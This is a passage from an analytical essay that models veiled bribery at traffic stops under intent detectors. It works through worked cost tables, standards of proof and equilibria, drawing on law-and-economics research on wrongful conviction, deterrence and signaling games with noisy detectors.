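Hinting remains worthwhile against the best detectors when R is 1, where silence and an open bribe cost the same and neither is very attractive. At the extremes, much weaker detectors are enough to stop it. When 30% of officers are honest, a detector that catches one requester in six is enough to make the driver keep quiet. When only 2% are honest, he would lose little by offering the bribe openly, and a similarly weak detector is enough to make him do so.

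Raising the penalty can therefore change the driver's choice twice. Suppose that 5% of officers are honest and their detector has a β of 0.75. If an arrest costs $2,000, the driver's best choice is an open bribe, with an expected cost of $147.50. If an arrest costs $3,000, his best choice is a hint, at $191, compared with $197.50 for an open bribe and $200 for silence. If it costs $4,000, his best choice is silence, because a hint now costs $228.50. If an authority raised the penalty from $2,000 to only $3,000, drivers would still offer bribes, but as hints.

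A clearer hint raises the threshold for β in both conditions, by R percentage points for each percentage point added to u. If the share of corrupt officers who understand the hint rises from 80% to 90%, the threshold rises from 0.60 to about 0.68 in the district with 10% honest officers and from 0.68 to 0.84 in the one with 5%. If only half understand it, the thresholds fall to about 0.38 and 0.21.

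The comprehension rate may depend on what the officer stands to gain. *Go Figure* (Mialon and Mialon, 2013) presents a model of indirect speech that covers veiled bribery, and predicts that speakers are more likely to use figurative speech when the listener benefits more from understanding them correctly. A bigger bribe gives a corrupt officer more reason to listen carefully, but it also reduces what the driver gains. Doubling the bribe to $100 in the first district lowers R from 0.75 to 0.5. Even if every corrupt officer then understood the hint, hinting would stop being worthwhile at β = 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the smaller bribe, when a fifth of them miss the hint. So with these prices the driver can't protect himself from the detector by offering more.

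### Choosing among several hints

So far the driver has had only one hint available, but he can also vary how direct his words are. This example uses the five wordings and invented response rates from the model without a detector. Suppose an honest officer now makes an arrest if either the words or the alarm is enough, and the two are independent. If the words alone lead to an arrest with probability a, the total probability is a + (1 − a)β. With a β of 0.5, the clear hint's arrest rate rises from 10% to 55%.

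The driver's expected costs where 5% of officers are honest are then as follows.

| Wording | No detector | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Vague hint | $130 | $174 | $201 | $219 |
| Clear hint | $81 | $121 | $146 | $162 |
| Thinly veiled offer | $113 | $131 | $142 | $149 |
| Open bribe | $148 | $148 | $148 | $148 |

The driver's best wording changes from a clear hint to a thinly veiled offer when β reaches about 0.72, and to an open offer of money only at about 0.96. Plainer wording becomes better because the alarm responds to his intent, which is the same however he phrases it. Vague words therefore don't protect him from the detector, but they still make a corrupt officer less likely to understand. Where 10% of officers are honest, the clear hint remains the best wording until β is about 0.64, after which he does best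 to say nothing.

The approach by small steps that Pinker and colleagues describe, from the beautiful morning to the policemen's benevolent association, also becomes riskier. If each of four remarks has an independent 20% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance that at least one does is 59%. (The chances probably aren't independent, since a driver who trembles at the first remark may well tremble at all of them. That would bring the total down.)

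A detector also changes how clear a hint must be before an honest officer will act. In Lee and Pinker's example, hints that leave officers between 80% and 99% sure of a bribe are safe. If the honest officer has the detector with a likelihood ratio of 8, he still needs odds of 99 to 1 to make an arrest, but an alarm multiplies his odds by 8. The words then only have to bring him to about 12.4 to 1, or 92.5%, so the alarm shrinks the safe range from 80–99% to 80–92.5%.

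The range closes completely when the likelihood ratio is about 25. At that ratio, the words need to bring the honest officer only to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, which is the level at which his corrupt colleague accepts. The three detectors compared earlier were each correct 90% of the time, but only the conservative one, with a ratio of 81, is strong enough to close the range.

Closing the range removes the completely safe hints, but hinting can still be worthwhile because an honest officer acts only after an alarm. A conservative detector that catches only 30% of requesters leaves the driver no safe hint, but in both of the districts above he should still take the risk. If the detector catches every requester, an honest officer will arrest the driver for any hint clear enough for a corrupt one, so hinting is no longer worthwhile.

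### When corrupt officers have the detector too

A corrupt officer can notice the driver's behaviour as easily as an honest one can, including the blushing, stammering and restless eye movements that Lee and Pinker mention as involuntary signs of shame. In their bribery story, the driver, Kyle, holds out his wallet with the corner of a fifty-dollar bill showing. The bill is evidence of his intent apart from his words, and he wants a corrupt officer to notice it.

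Suppose, then, that both kinds of officer have the same detector. A corrupt officer who gets an alarm takes it as confirmation that the driver is offering a bribe, and otherwise he goes by the words as before. He now misses the hint only if he doesn't understand the words and the detector gives no alarm, which has probability (1 − u)(1 − β). His comprehension rate therefore rises from u to

u + (1 − u)β

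Putting this in place of u in the first condition gives β < [u + (1 − u)β]R. Collecting the terms in β, we find that

veiling beats silence when β < uR / [1 − (1 − u)R]

This applies when (1 − u)R is below 1, which is always the case when silence is the alternative. In the district with 10% honest officers, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71.

The second condition becomes 1 − β > (1 − u)(1 − β)R. For any β below 1 we can divide both sides by 1 − β, and the detector's hit rate drops out:

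veiling beats an open request when (1 − u)R < 1

In the district with 5% honest officers, (1 − u)R is about 0.32, so hinting beats an open bribe for every β below 1. It also beats silence, because R is above 1 and corrupt officers always respond to hints more often than honest ones do. At a β of 0.8, for example, a hint costs $135 and an open bribe costs $147.50. The hint would cost $158 if only honest officers had the detector.

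The reason is that a shared detector turns a hint into a gamble between an open bribe and an undetected hint. If the alarm sounds, every officer knows what the driver wants, and he gets the same result as if he had said it openly. If it doesn't sound, honest officers let the remark pass and most corrupt ones still understand it. The cost of a hint is therefore

β × (cost of an open bribe) + (1 − β) × (cost of an undetected hint)

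A hint that may be detected is a gamble between an undetected hint and an open bribe. If an undetected hint is better for the driver than an open bribe, so is the gamble, and a driver willing to offer money openly might as well try a hint first. In the district with 10% honest officers, an open bribe is worse than a ticket, so he still keeps quiet if the detector is good enough. The gamble is worse when only honest officers have the detector, because an alarm then gets him arrested by honest officers but doesn't help corrupt ones understand him.

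This protection depends on what corrupt officers do when there is no alarm. We have assumed that they still accept 80% of such hints, but in the earlier example, the absence of an alarm lowered an officer's belief that the driver was offering a bribe from 50% to 18%, so a cautious officer might ignore the driver's remark. An officer who fears a sting has a particular reason to wait for an alarm, because an undercover agent posing as a driver doesn't really intend to bribe him, and a detector that responded to real intent would usually not go off.

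Suppose corrupt officers accept a share w of the hints that raise no alarm. The conditions above then hold with w in place of u. In the first district, if w falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.6, its value when corrupt officers had no detector. In the second, hinting is better than an open bribe only if w is above about 0.37. If corrupt officers accept nothing without an alarm, both kinds of officer act with probability β, and a hint is never better than both alternatives. So sharing the detector protects hinting only if corrupt officers still act on their own understanding of the words when there is no alarm.

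Even in the favourable case, a shared detector doesn't leave the driver better off than no detector. In the first district, the cost of a hint rises from $92 with no detector to $200 at the threshold. Pawlick and colleagues do find that a deceptive sender can gain from a better detector, but for a different reason. In their example, a network's defender can disguise real systems as decoys and decoys as real systems, while an attacker tries to detect the disguise. When one system in ten is a decoy, an attacker with a poor detector ignores the detector and attacks everything, which does the defender great harm. An attacker with a better detector takes it into account and sometimes withdraws. But when four systems in ten are decoys, the defender does best against the poorest of the three detectors in the paper's comparison.

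The driver can gain in this way, but only if honest officers don't punish every alarm. If both kinds of officer have the detector but the honest ones never dare to act on it, the cost of a hint in the first district falls as the detector improves, from $92 at a β of 0 to $65 at a β of 1.

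## When can a hearer afford to act on an alarm?

So far the honest officer has arrested everyone who set off his detector, including any innocent driver who only wanted to pay his fine on the spot. A real officer would hesitate, because a false arrest can get him into trouble. Pinker and colleagues don't give a formula for how sure he needs to be, so the rule below comes from ordinary decision theory. Like the earlier conditions, it extends their model and is not a published result.

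Let G now stand for the officer's gain from arresting a requester (rather than the driver's gain from a bribe), and let F be the officer's loss from arresting an innocent speaker. Both are measured against writing a ticket and moving on. If the officer thinks the driver is a requester with probability P, an arrest is worth P·G − (1 − P)·F to him on average. This is positive when the odds of guilt, P/(1 − P), are above F/G. Putting in the odds after an alarm gives the rule:

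act on an alarm when [π/(1 − π)] × (β/α) ≥ F/G

The same rule can be written as a standard of proof, τ, which is the probability of guilt above which the officer will punish:

τ = F/(F + G)

An officer who loses nine times as much from a false arrest as he gains from a good one needs to be 90% sure before he makes an arrest. The 99% that Lee and Pinker imagine for an honest officer implies that he loses 99 times as much from a false arrest as he gains from a good one. The 80% for their corrupt officer implies that he would lose four times as much from being caught in a sting as he gains from the bribe.

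### A detector that catches nine requesters in ten

Suppose that 5% of the drivers who make the remark intend a bribe and that the detector catches 90% of them. Out of 20,000 drivers who make the remark, 1,000 intend a bribe, and 900 of those set off the alarm. The number of innocent drivers who also set it off depends on α.

| False-positive rate (α) | Requesters who set off the alarm | Innocent speakers who set it off | Probability of guilt after an alarm | Officer acts if F/G is at most |
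| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 900 | 1,900 | 32% | 0.47 |
| 2% | 900 | 380 | 70% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 900 | 190 | 83% | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 900 | 95 | 90% | 9.5 |

With a false-positive rate of 10%, two out of three alarms are false. An officer who must be 90% sure before acting needs a rate of about 0.5%, and one who must be 99% sure needs about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 innocent remarks.

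A detector that catches nine requesters in ten can therefore leave all of them unpunished, if officers ignore its alarms. In the district where 10% of officers are honest, a hint costs the driver $254 if honest officers act on every alarm, and he does better to keep quiet. If they ignore the alarms, a hint costs him $92, the same as with no detector.

With a fixed detector, a small change in the officer's stakes can make all the difference. At a false-positive rate of 2%, an officer who loses twice as much from a false arrest as he gains from a good one acts on every alarm. If he loses two and a half times as much, he acts on none. (In a real police force F and G would vary between officers, so the share of alarms that lead to an arrest would fall more gradually.)

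This assumes that officers do the arithmetic correctly, which they may not. *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014) describes an experiment by Sonnemans and van Dijk in which participants judged guilt on uncertain evidence. They often reached the wrong verdict and tended towards unfounded convictions. An officer who hears that a detector is "90% accurate" could easily make the same mistake, and the driver would then face a greater risk than the rule implies.

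An officer can also look for more evidence. If he has other detectors with the same hit and false-alarm rates (90% and 10%) and independent errors, a second alarm raises the probability of guilt from 32% to 81%, and a third raises it to about 97%. But independence is a strong assumption, because a driver who is nervous around the police may set off all three detectors for the same innocent reason.

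### Where to set the alarm

An officer whose detector produces a score can choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. He should keep lowering it until the next score down would bring in too many innocent people to be worth it, which happens where

likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold = (F/G) × (1 − π)/π

In the earlier example, scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for innocent speakers and on 2 for requesters. The likelihood ratio of a score x is then e^(2x − 2), so the best threshold is 1 + ½ ln[(F/G) × (1 − π)/π].

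| Base rate (π) | Standard of proof (τ) | Best threshold | Requesters caught (β) | False alarms (α) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 90% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.47 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 90% | 3.57 | 5.8% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 99% | 4.77 | 0.3% | below 0.0001% |

A threshold is too low if the average alarm only just meets the standard of proof. With a base rate of 5% and a standard of 90%, this happens at a threshold of about 3.2. Drivers who score only just above 3.2 are about 81% likely to be requesters, so the officer loses by arresting them, and these losses cancel out everything he gains on the clearer cases.

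The table also shows that a heavy penalty for false accusation protects people who hint. At a base rate of 5%, raising F from G to 9G cuts the share of requesters caught from 32% to about 6%. In the district with 10% honest officers, the driver keeps hinting as long as β is below uR, which is 0.6 there, so he hints in every row but the first. To stop him at a base rate of 5%, honest officers would have to be willing to arrest people who were only 19% likely to be requesters. Where 30% of officers are honest, the driver stops at a much lower β, and it would be enough for officers to arrest people who were at least 50% likely to be requesters.

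Better evidence eventually overcomes the penalty. With a base rate of 5% and a standard of 90%, the centres of the two bell curves must be about 3.5 standard deviations apart, instead of 2, for the officer to catch 60% of requesters. At first, however, better evidence also produces more false positives among innocent speakers. As the separation grows from 2 to 3, the best threshold falls from 3.57 to 3.21, and the false-positive rate rises from about 0.02% to 0.07%. This happens because the officer ignores nearly all the evidence when it is weak and acts on more of it as it improves.

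### False alarms on people who said nothing

A detector that responds to a tremor or a facial expression can also go off when a driver has said nothing. Suppose that honest officers arrest silent drivers after an alarm too, and that silent drivers set it off at the rate α. Silence is then no longer safe. Its expected cost is c1 + α·L, where L is still the driver's expected loss if every honest officer arrests him. A hint costs c1 − u·R·L + β·L, so

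veiling beats silence when β − α < uR

Deterrence now depends on the difference between the two rates. If α is 10%, the detector has to catch 70% of requesters to silence the driver in the district with 10% honest officers, compared with 60% when silence was safe.

The table below gives the driver's expected costs in this district at three thresholds, again using the two bell curves and assuming that honest officers act on every alarm.

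| Threshold | β | α | Silence | Hint | Open bribe | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | $204 | $182 | $245 | Hint |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | $229 | $243 | $245 | Silence |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | $290 | $268 | $245 | Open bribe |

If the threshold is lowered from 2 to 1, the driver keeps quiet. A threshold of 0 catches nearly every driver who makes a request, but it also catches half of the silent ones, so keeping quiet becomes his worst option. He might as well offer the money openly, since every corrupt officer will understand him.

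With these bell curves, β − α is largest at a threshold of 1, whatever the base rate and the officer's stakes. This threshold is best for deterring the driver, but it may be bad for the officer, because at a base rate of 5%, only about 22% of the speakers who set off the alarm would be requesters. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* draws a similar contrast between legal systems, arguing that the common law's standard of proof does not minimize expected error but may well provide the strongest incentives to behave well, while civil law's higher standard gives some weight to avoiding error for its own sake.

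The detector might also respond to what the driver is thinking rather than to what he means by his words. A would-be briber who keeps quiet might then set it off almost as often as one who hints. For him, β − α would be close to zero, so he would gain very little by keeping quiet. Such a detector could therefore be excellent at identifying would-be bribers and still fail to discourage bribery.

### Does punishing the innocent weaken deterrence?

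Economists of law reached the same expression by another route. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, set out a result that goes back to Ivan Png's work of 1986. If a guilty person escapes with probability ε1, an innocent one is convicted with probability ε2 and the sanction is s, people commit the crime when it is worth more to them than

(1 − ε1 − ε2)·s

Since ε1 is 1 − β and ε2 is α, this equals (β − α)·s. In their example, a criminal has a 50% chance of a $50 fine, which deters everyone who would gain less than $25 from the crime. If innocent people also have a 10% chance of the fine, they lose $5 on average, and the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20 from the crime. Raising the rate of wrongful convictions or wrongful acquittals by one percentage point weakens deterrence by the same amount.

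Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objects that only some mistaken convictions weaken deterrence. A person can be wrongly convicted of someone else's bank robbery whether or not he robs banks himself, so that risk gives him no reason to rob one. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that each conviction of the wrong person also lets the real culprit go, which weakens deterrence. This dispute hardly matters for the officer at the roadside, who knows whom he is dealing with and is unsure only whether the driver has offered a bribe. Lando calls an error of this kind a mistake about the act, and he accepts that such mistakes weaken deterrence when the choice is between only two options.

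His second objection is more relevant. When people can choose how far to comply, the risk of a mistake may make them overcomply. A motorist who worries about an inaccurate speed gun may drive well below the limit. A driver might also avoid any remark about fines or paperwork and keep his hands on the wheel, if doing so made a false alarm less likely. He would have no reason to bother only if the alarm had little to do with his behaviour. According to earlier work that Lando cites, this is unlikely for legal errors in general. It seems more likely for a detector that responds to nerves, which a driver can't easily control.

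In *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, Lando and Mungan (2018) also dispute that the two errors do equal harm. The working paper of the same name points out that people who obey the law are less likely to come before a court at all. To add this to the driver's condition, suppose officers run the detector on every driver who makes an ambiguous remark but on only a share k of those who say nothing. Hinting then beats silence when β − kα < uR. With α at 10% and k at 20%, the detector has to catch 62% of requesters to silence the driver in the district with 10% honest officers, which is close to the original 60%. Officers can therefore deter hints more easily if they don't run the detector on silent drivers.

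Two laboratory experiments test the basic result. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012), students decided whether to steal 10 euros from another participant and risk a 10-euro fine. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, 29.2% of choices were to steal. The figure was 81.3% when half the thieves escaped, 86.5% when every thief and half of the honest participants paid, and 77.1% when both error rates were a quarter. The difference β − α is 0.5 in each of the last three cases, so the theory predicts about equal rates of theft, and they were roughly equal. The experiment is a fairly easy test, though, because theft brought in nothing on average without errors, and any error made it profitable.

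In a second study with 144 students who each made one choice, 75.0% stole when thieves might escape and 91.7% stole when honest people might be fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute this gap to risk aversion, since a fine hurts more when one has less. The fine could leave an honest participant who had 10 euros with nothing, while a thief would still have at least 10 euros after paying it. When they changed the starting amounts to equalize the expected benefit of stealing, the gap disappeared.

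The driver's case has no such asymmetry. The thief keeps the stolen money when he pays his fine, but a driver arrested by an honest officer has gained nothing from his hint, so he is in the same position as a silent driver arrested by mistake. Risk aversion makes an arrest worse for both, which is like lowering R, but one point of β still offsets one point of α.

Markussen and colleagues tested 390 economics students in a game where each person can contribute to a common pool or keep the money, and free riders pay a fine. Mistakenly fining contributors reduced contributions as much as mistakenly letting free riders off. They also describe a game by Dickson, Gordon and Huber in which one participant used unreliable reports to decide whom to punish. The two errors had similar effects at first, but contributions then fell faster when the reports could wrongly implicate contributors, because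 the participant in charge punished less often. The same hesitation protects the driver when honest officers can't trust their alarms.

### Blackstone's ratio

The best-known statement about how to weigh the two errors comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer" (quoted in *The Blackstone ratio, modified*, 2025). If this is read as a statement about stakes, F is ten times G. The standard of proof is then 10/11, or about 91%, and the detector that catches 90% of requesters at a base rate of 5% needs a false-positive rate below about 0.47%. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, report that proposed ratios have historically ranged from 1 to at least 1,000. At a ratio of 1, this detector could have a false-positive rate of 4.7%, and at 1,000 it could have only about one false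 alarm in 21,000 innocent remarks.

Blackstone's words can also be read as a target for the number of errors of each kind, but a very poor detector can meet that target. One such detector catches 5% of requesters and gives false alarms on 0.5% of innocent speakers. Out of 20,000 remarks, 1,000 of them requests, 950 requesters escape and officers arrest 95 innocent people, so the ratio is exactly ten to one. But officers arrest only 50 requesters, so about two-thirds of the people they arrest are innocent. *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) rejects using this ratio to set the standard of proof. It proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted of a serious crime with his risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted.

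Deterrence alone doesn't obviously explain why F should be so much larger than G if Png is right that the two errors do equal damage. Obidzinski and Oytana (2016), in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard*, note that if the harm from crime were the only social cost, the best standard would be the preponderance of evidence, or 50%, even in criminal trials. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) explain high standards of evidence by the fact that punishment is itself costly. Mungan (2011), in *A Utilitarian Justification for Heightened Standards of Proof in Criminal Trials*, gives another reason, which is that innocent people take precautions to avoid false convictions. An innocent driver might do this by never mentioning the fine, which would also change the base rate.

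Many people seem to care more about wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals, even without legal instructions. *Experimental Evidence of Type I and Type II Error Tradeoffs* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Hudja and colleagues in which participants divided a fixed number of points between reducing the two errors. Most gave priority to preventing wrongful convictions, though some did the opposite and others sought a balance.

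*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that history provides no compelling reason to keep Blackstone's principle today. The principle became prominent partly because death was the only penalty for many crimes in his time and earlier. Its weight should therefore depend on how the hearer responds to an alarm. An arrest for bribery can ruin an innocent driver, so it seems reasonable to let ten or more guilty drivers go to avoid arresting one innocent driver. Ending the conversation and writing the ticket does an innocent driver almost no harm, so an officer can do that on weak evidence. But this does not discourage hints, because a driver who said nothing would have got the ticket anyway.

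## What happens when speakers and hearers adapt to each other?

In the calculations so far, the driver chose his words against officers with a fixed policy, and the honest officer judged his alarms against a fixed base rate of requesters. In practice each would respond to the other. If honest officers punish every alarm, fewer drivers will hint, so a larger share of alarms will be false.

Suppose R is below 1, so a would-be briber who doesn't hint says nothing. Honest officers choose ρ, the share of alarms they punish. As before, G is an honest officer's gain from arresting a requester and F is his loss from arresting an innocent speaker. Corrupt officers have no detector and understand a share u of hints. The results are unpublished and extend the model of Pinker and colleagues, but they have the same structure as a well-known game between the police and the public.

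### Three outcomes

A hint to an honest officer now ends in an arrest with probability ρβ, so hinting beats silence when ρβ < uR. By the earlier rule for acting on an alarm, an honest officer breaks even on punishing alarms when the base rate is

π = Fα / (Fα + Gβ)

Above this break-even base rate he should punish alarms, and below it he should ignore them.

If the base rate would still be below break-even when every would-be briber hints, honest officers ignore their alarms. Every would-be briber then hints, and the detector has no effect.

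If the base rate would be above break-even and β is at most uR, honest officers punish every alarm. All would-be bribers still hint, because the chance of meeting a corrupt officer makes hinting worth the risk.

If the base rate would be above break-even and β is greater than uR, neither side can settle on a single course. When officers punish every alarm, would-be bribers keep quiet. All the alarms are then false, so officers stop punishing them, and the hints come back. The only stable outcome is a mixture, in which some would-be bribers hint and officers punish some alarms. Officers will treat identical alarms differently only if they do equally well either way, which holds the base rate at break-even. Would-be bribers will split only if hinting and silence cost the same, so ρβ must equal uR. The mixture is therefore

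π = Fα / (Fα + Gβ) and ρ = uR/β

This can happen without anyone choosing at random, as long as some drivers hint and others don't, and some officers are stricter than others. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, adds that people can reach such a mixture without much reasoning, by switching to whatever has recently worked better.

Suppose honest officers have stopped 20,000 drivers. Of these, 1,000 would like to offer a bribe, and the other 19,000 all make the remark innocently. Let F = G, β = 0.9 and uR = 0.6, as in the district with 10% honest officers. If α is 10%, the break-even base rate is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. Even if all 1,000 would-be bribers hint, they make up only 5% of speakers, which is below the break-even rate. Officers therefore ignore the alarms, and every would-be briber hints.

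If α is 2%, the break-even base rate falls to 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%. With 19,000 innocent speakers, 422 would-be bribers hint, or 42% of all would-be bribers. Officers punish the speaker after two in three of their alarms (0.6/0.9).

| False-positive rate (α) | Would-be bribers who hint | Share of alarms punished | Requesters arrested | Innocent speakers arrested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
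| 10% | 1,000 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 422 | 67% | 253 | 253 |
| 1% | 211 | 67% | 127 | 127 |
| 0.5% | 106 | 67% | 63 | 63 |

The first outcome changes to the third when the false-positive rate α falls below about 4.7%. At that point, the risk that a hint to an honest officer ends in arrest jumps from zero to 60%. Further improvements to the detector reduce the number of hints, but the risk stays at 60% because ρβ always equals uR.

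Alarms also don't become more reliable. In every row with arrests, half of the people arrested are innocent, because officers with F equal to G need to be 50% sure of guilt and would-be bribers keep hinting until an alarm is right exactly half the time. Honest officers therefore gain nothing on balance from making arrests. The public benefits from fewer bribes, and innocent drivers benefit from fewer false arrests. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, find something similar in a model where the hearer pays to check whether a claim is a lie. In the equilibrium that is best for the hearer, the value of what he learns from the checks exactly equals their cost, and he gains only because the threat of a check deters some lies.

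These numbers hold u fixed, which favors the driver. A corrupt officer who knows that 98% of the people who say this aren't offering a bribe has little reason to try to take the money, unless he can sound out the driver without much risk or effort.

### Heavier penalties

The base rate in the mixed outcome depends only on the detector and the honest officer's stakes, while the driver's prices affect only ρ. If the cost of an arrest doubles from $2,000 to $4,000, R falls from 0.75 to about 0.36 and officers punish 32% of alarms instead of 67%, but 42% of would-be bribers still hint. For innocent speakers, the expected cost of an alarm in front of an honest officer stays at $1,200 (two-thirds of $1,800 before the change, 32% of $3,800 after).

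Tsebelis proved the general version of this for drivers who decide whether to speed and police who decide whether to enforce the limit. In equilibrium, raising the fine doesn't change how often drivers speed, but it makes the police enforce the limit less often. Rewarding people who obey the law has the same effect. He calls the mistake of treating the police like the weather, with a fixed probability of turning up, the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) reached the same conclusion from two more models, including one in which both sides are unsure of the other's payoffs.

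For hints, the result applies only once both sides mix. Suppose the detector catches only half of requesters, with α still at 2%. At a penalty of $2,000, uR is 0.6, so every would-be briber hints even though honest officers punish every alarm. Raising the penalty to $4,000 lowers uR to 0.28 and produces the mixed outcome, in which 76% of would-be bribers hint. Further increases only make officers more lenient.

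The penalty for false arrest, F, by contrast, changes the number of hints. If F rises from G to 2G in the original example, the share of would-be bribers who hint doubles to 84%. If F rises to 9G, the break-even base rate is above 5%, so officers ignore alarms and all would-be bribers hint.

The result also depends on officers deciding about each alarm for themselves. If their department could bind them to punish slightly more than two-thirds of alarms, no would-be briber would hint, and officers would make about 253 false arrests, the same as before. Under such a rule, raising the penalty to $4,000 would reduce false arrests to 120, because punishing about 32% of alarms would be enough to deter hints. But everyone arrested would be innocent, so officers would want to abandon the rule.

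It is doubtful whether real people respond to penalties in this way. Rauhut and Junker (2009) concluded from laboratory experiments that they don't, as their title states: *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. But Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, points out that many field studies failed to show that heavier punishment reduces crime, and Tsebelis's argument would explain that failure. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, found that fines deterred people from breaking a rule in an inspection game, but standard theory also predicts this for their version of the game, so the result doesn't count against Tsebelis.

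At traffic stops, a heavier penalty would probably reduce hints for a while. Officers would become less suspicious only after noticing that more of the remarks they took for hints were innocent, and an officer who writes a ticket and drives away seldom learns whether the driver was hinting.

### When innocent speakers drop the phrase

So far the 19,000 innocent drivers have kept making the remark whatever happened to them. But they can easily ask about the fine in other words, and many might do so if the remark carried even a small risk of arrest.

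In the mixed outcome, their departure makes the phrase rarer but leaves it just as deniable. If half of them stop using it, the number of would-be bribers who use it also halves, from 422 to 211. Otherwise the base rate would rise above 2.2% and officers would punish every alarm.

The base rate rises only if requesters stay when innocent speakers leave, which requires β to be at most uR. Suppose R is 0.95 and corrupt officers understand 97% of hints, so uR is about 0.92. The detector again has a β of 0.9 and an α of 2%. Since β is below uR, all would-be bribers hint, even though honest officers punish every alarm.

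| Innocent speakers per 100 requesters | Base rate (π) | Belief after no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,900 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% |
| 25 | 80% | 29% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% |

An honest officer will punish the words even without an alarm if the odds after no alarm, π/(1 − π) × (1 − β)/(1 − α), reach F/G. When F equals G, this requires odds of 0.98/0.1, or 9.8 to 1, before the detector is consulted, which is a base rate of about 91%. The phrase is then no longer deniable, because the words justify an arrest even when the detector raises no alarm.

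Would-be bribers can't all keep hinting after this, because every honest officer would arrest them for it, and with R below 1 they would do better to stay silent. Both sides return to mixed strategies, but at a base rate of 91% instead of 2.2%. Honest officers arrest every driver who sets off an alarm and about a fifth of those who don't. An innocent speaker's risk of arrest by an honest officer rises from 2% to about 23%, so the few innocent people who still use the phrase have a strong reason to stop. Would-be bribers then need a new phrase that innocent people still use.

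With a fixed detector, each innocent speaker runs the same 2% risk however many others have stopped using the phrase, and those who value it enough will keep using it. But if officers can adjust the threshold at which the alarm sounds, innocent speakers who leave can lead others to leave too. As requesters become a larger share of the remaining speakers, an officer does better with a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms and drives away more innocent speakers.

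With the two bell curves from before and F equal to G, the officer's best threshold falsely flags 0.7% of innocent speakers when the base rate is 5% and 54% when it is 90%. In the district with 10% honest officers, though, the spiral would stop early, because would-be bribers also start to stop using the hint once the base rate reaches about 18%, where the detector catches 60% of requesters. The hints most likely to become notorious are therefore the ones that requesters find too useful to give up.

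### A speaker who always wants to be misread

Pawlick and colleagues give the fullest published analysis of a signaling game in which both sides adapt to a noisy detector. The sender's type is 0 or 1, and he sends the message 0 or 1. The detector then either raises an alarm or does not, and the receiver guesses the sender's type. Sending a message does not directly reduce the sender's payoff.

Because the sender always gains from a wrong guess, the types never reveal themselves by sending different signals. The outcome depends on the prior, which is the share of each type in the population. In the network example, production systems are normally active and decoys, called honeypots, are normally inactive, unless the defender disguises one as the other. An attacker detects 90% of disguises and gets false alarms on 30% of undisguised systems, then decides whether to attack or withdraw.

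| Share of honeypots | Defender | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 9% | Makes all systems look alike, active or inactive | Always attacks |
| 9–19% | Makes all systems look active | Always attacks |
| 19–67% | Disguises some of each type | Goes by appearances unless there is an alarm |
| 67–83% | Makes all systems look inactive | Always withdraws |
| Above 83% | Makes all systems look alike, active or inactive | Always withdraws |

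In four of the five ranges, the attacker ignores a detector that catches 90% of disguises, for the same reason an honest officer ignores his alarms when requesters are rare. The detector affects the attacker's decision only in the middle range. If 28% of systems are honeypots, the defender makes about half of the honeypots look active and about 9% of the production systems look inactive. After an alarm, the attacker disbelieves what he sees 83% of the time.

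Pooling breaks down in the middle range because of false alarms. Suppose the defender made every system look active and the attacker attacked unless he got an alarm. A disguised honeypot would then fool him only 10% of the time. If the defender left a honeypot inactive and the attacker judged it the same way, a false alarm would lead him to mistake it for a production system 30% of the time, so the defender would fool him more often without the disguise.

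The first of the paper's four main findings is that better detectors eliminate some of the equilibria in which everyone sends the same message, because the middle range widens as β − α grows.

Second, aggressive detectors, with many hits and many false alarms, encourage more truthful messages than conservative ones. When the receiver's stakes are equal and the prior is in the middle range, the paper's formulas imply that 75% of messages are true with a β of 0.9 and an α of 0.3, but only 25% with a β of 0.7 and an α of 0.1. The receiver still does equally well with either detector in the numerical examples, because someone who knows that most messages are false can learn from them too.

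The third finding is that, for a given β − α, the receiver does best when the two error rates are equal. Pawlick and colleagues found this in numerical experiments and leave the proof for future work. The fourth is that a deceiver can gain from a more accurate detector, as in the earlier case where one system in ten is a decoy. This can happen because the boundaries between the ranges depend on the receiver's stakes and not on the sender's, so a better detector can move the game into the middle range even when that benefits the sender.

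The second finding doesn't carry over to hints. Suppose there are 19 innocent speakers per would-be briber, F equals G, and uR is 0.6. Of the three earlier detectors that are each right 90% of the time, the conservative one (β = 0.81, α = 0.01) cuts the share of would-be bribers who hint to 23%. The other two give so many false alarms that officers ignore them, and all would-be bribers hint. A detector deters hints only if honest officers are willing to act on it, and when requesters are rare, that depends mainly on a low false-positive rate.

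### A speaker who wants one hearer to understand

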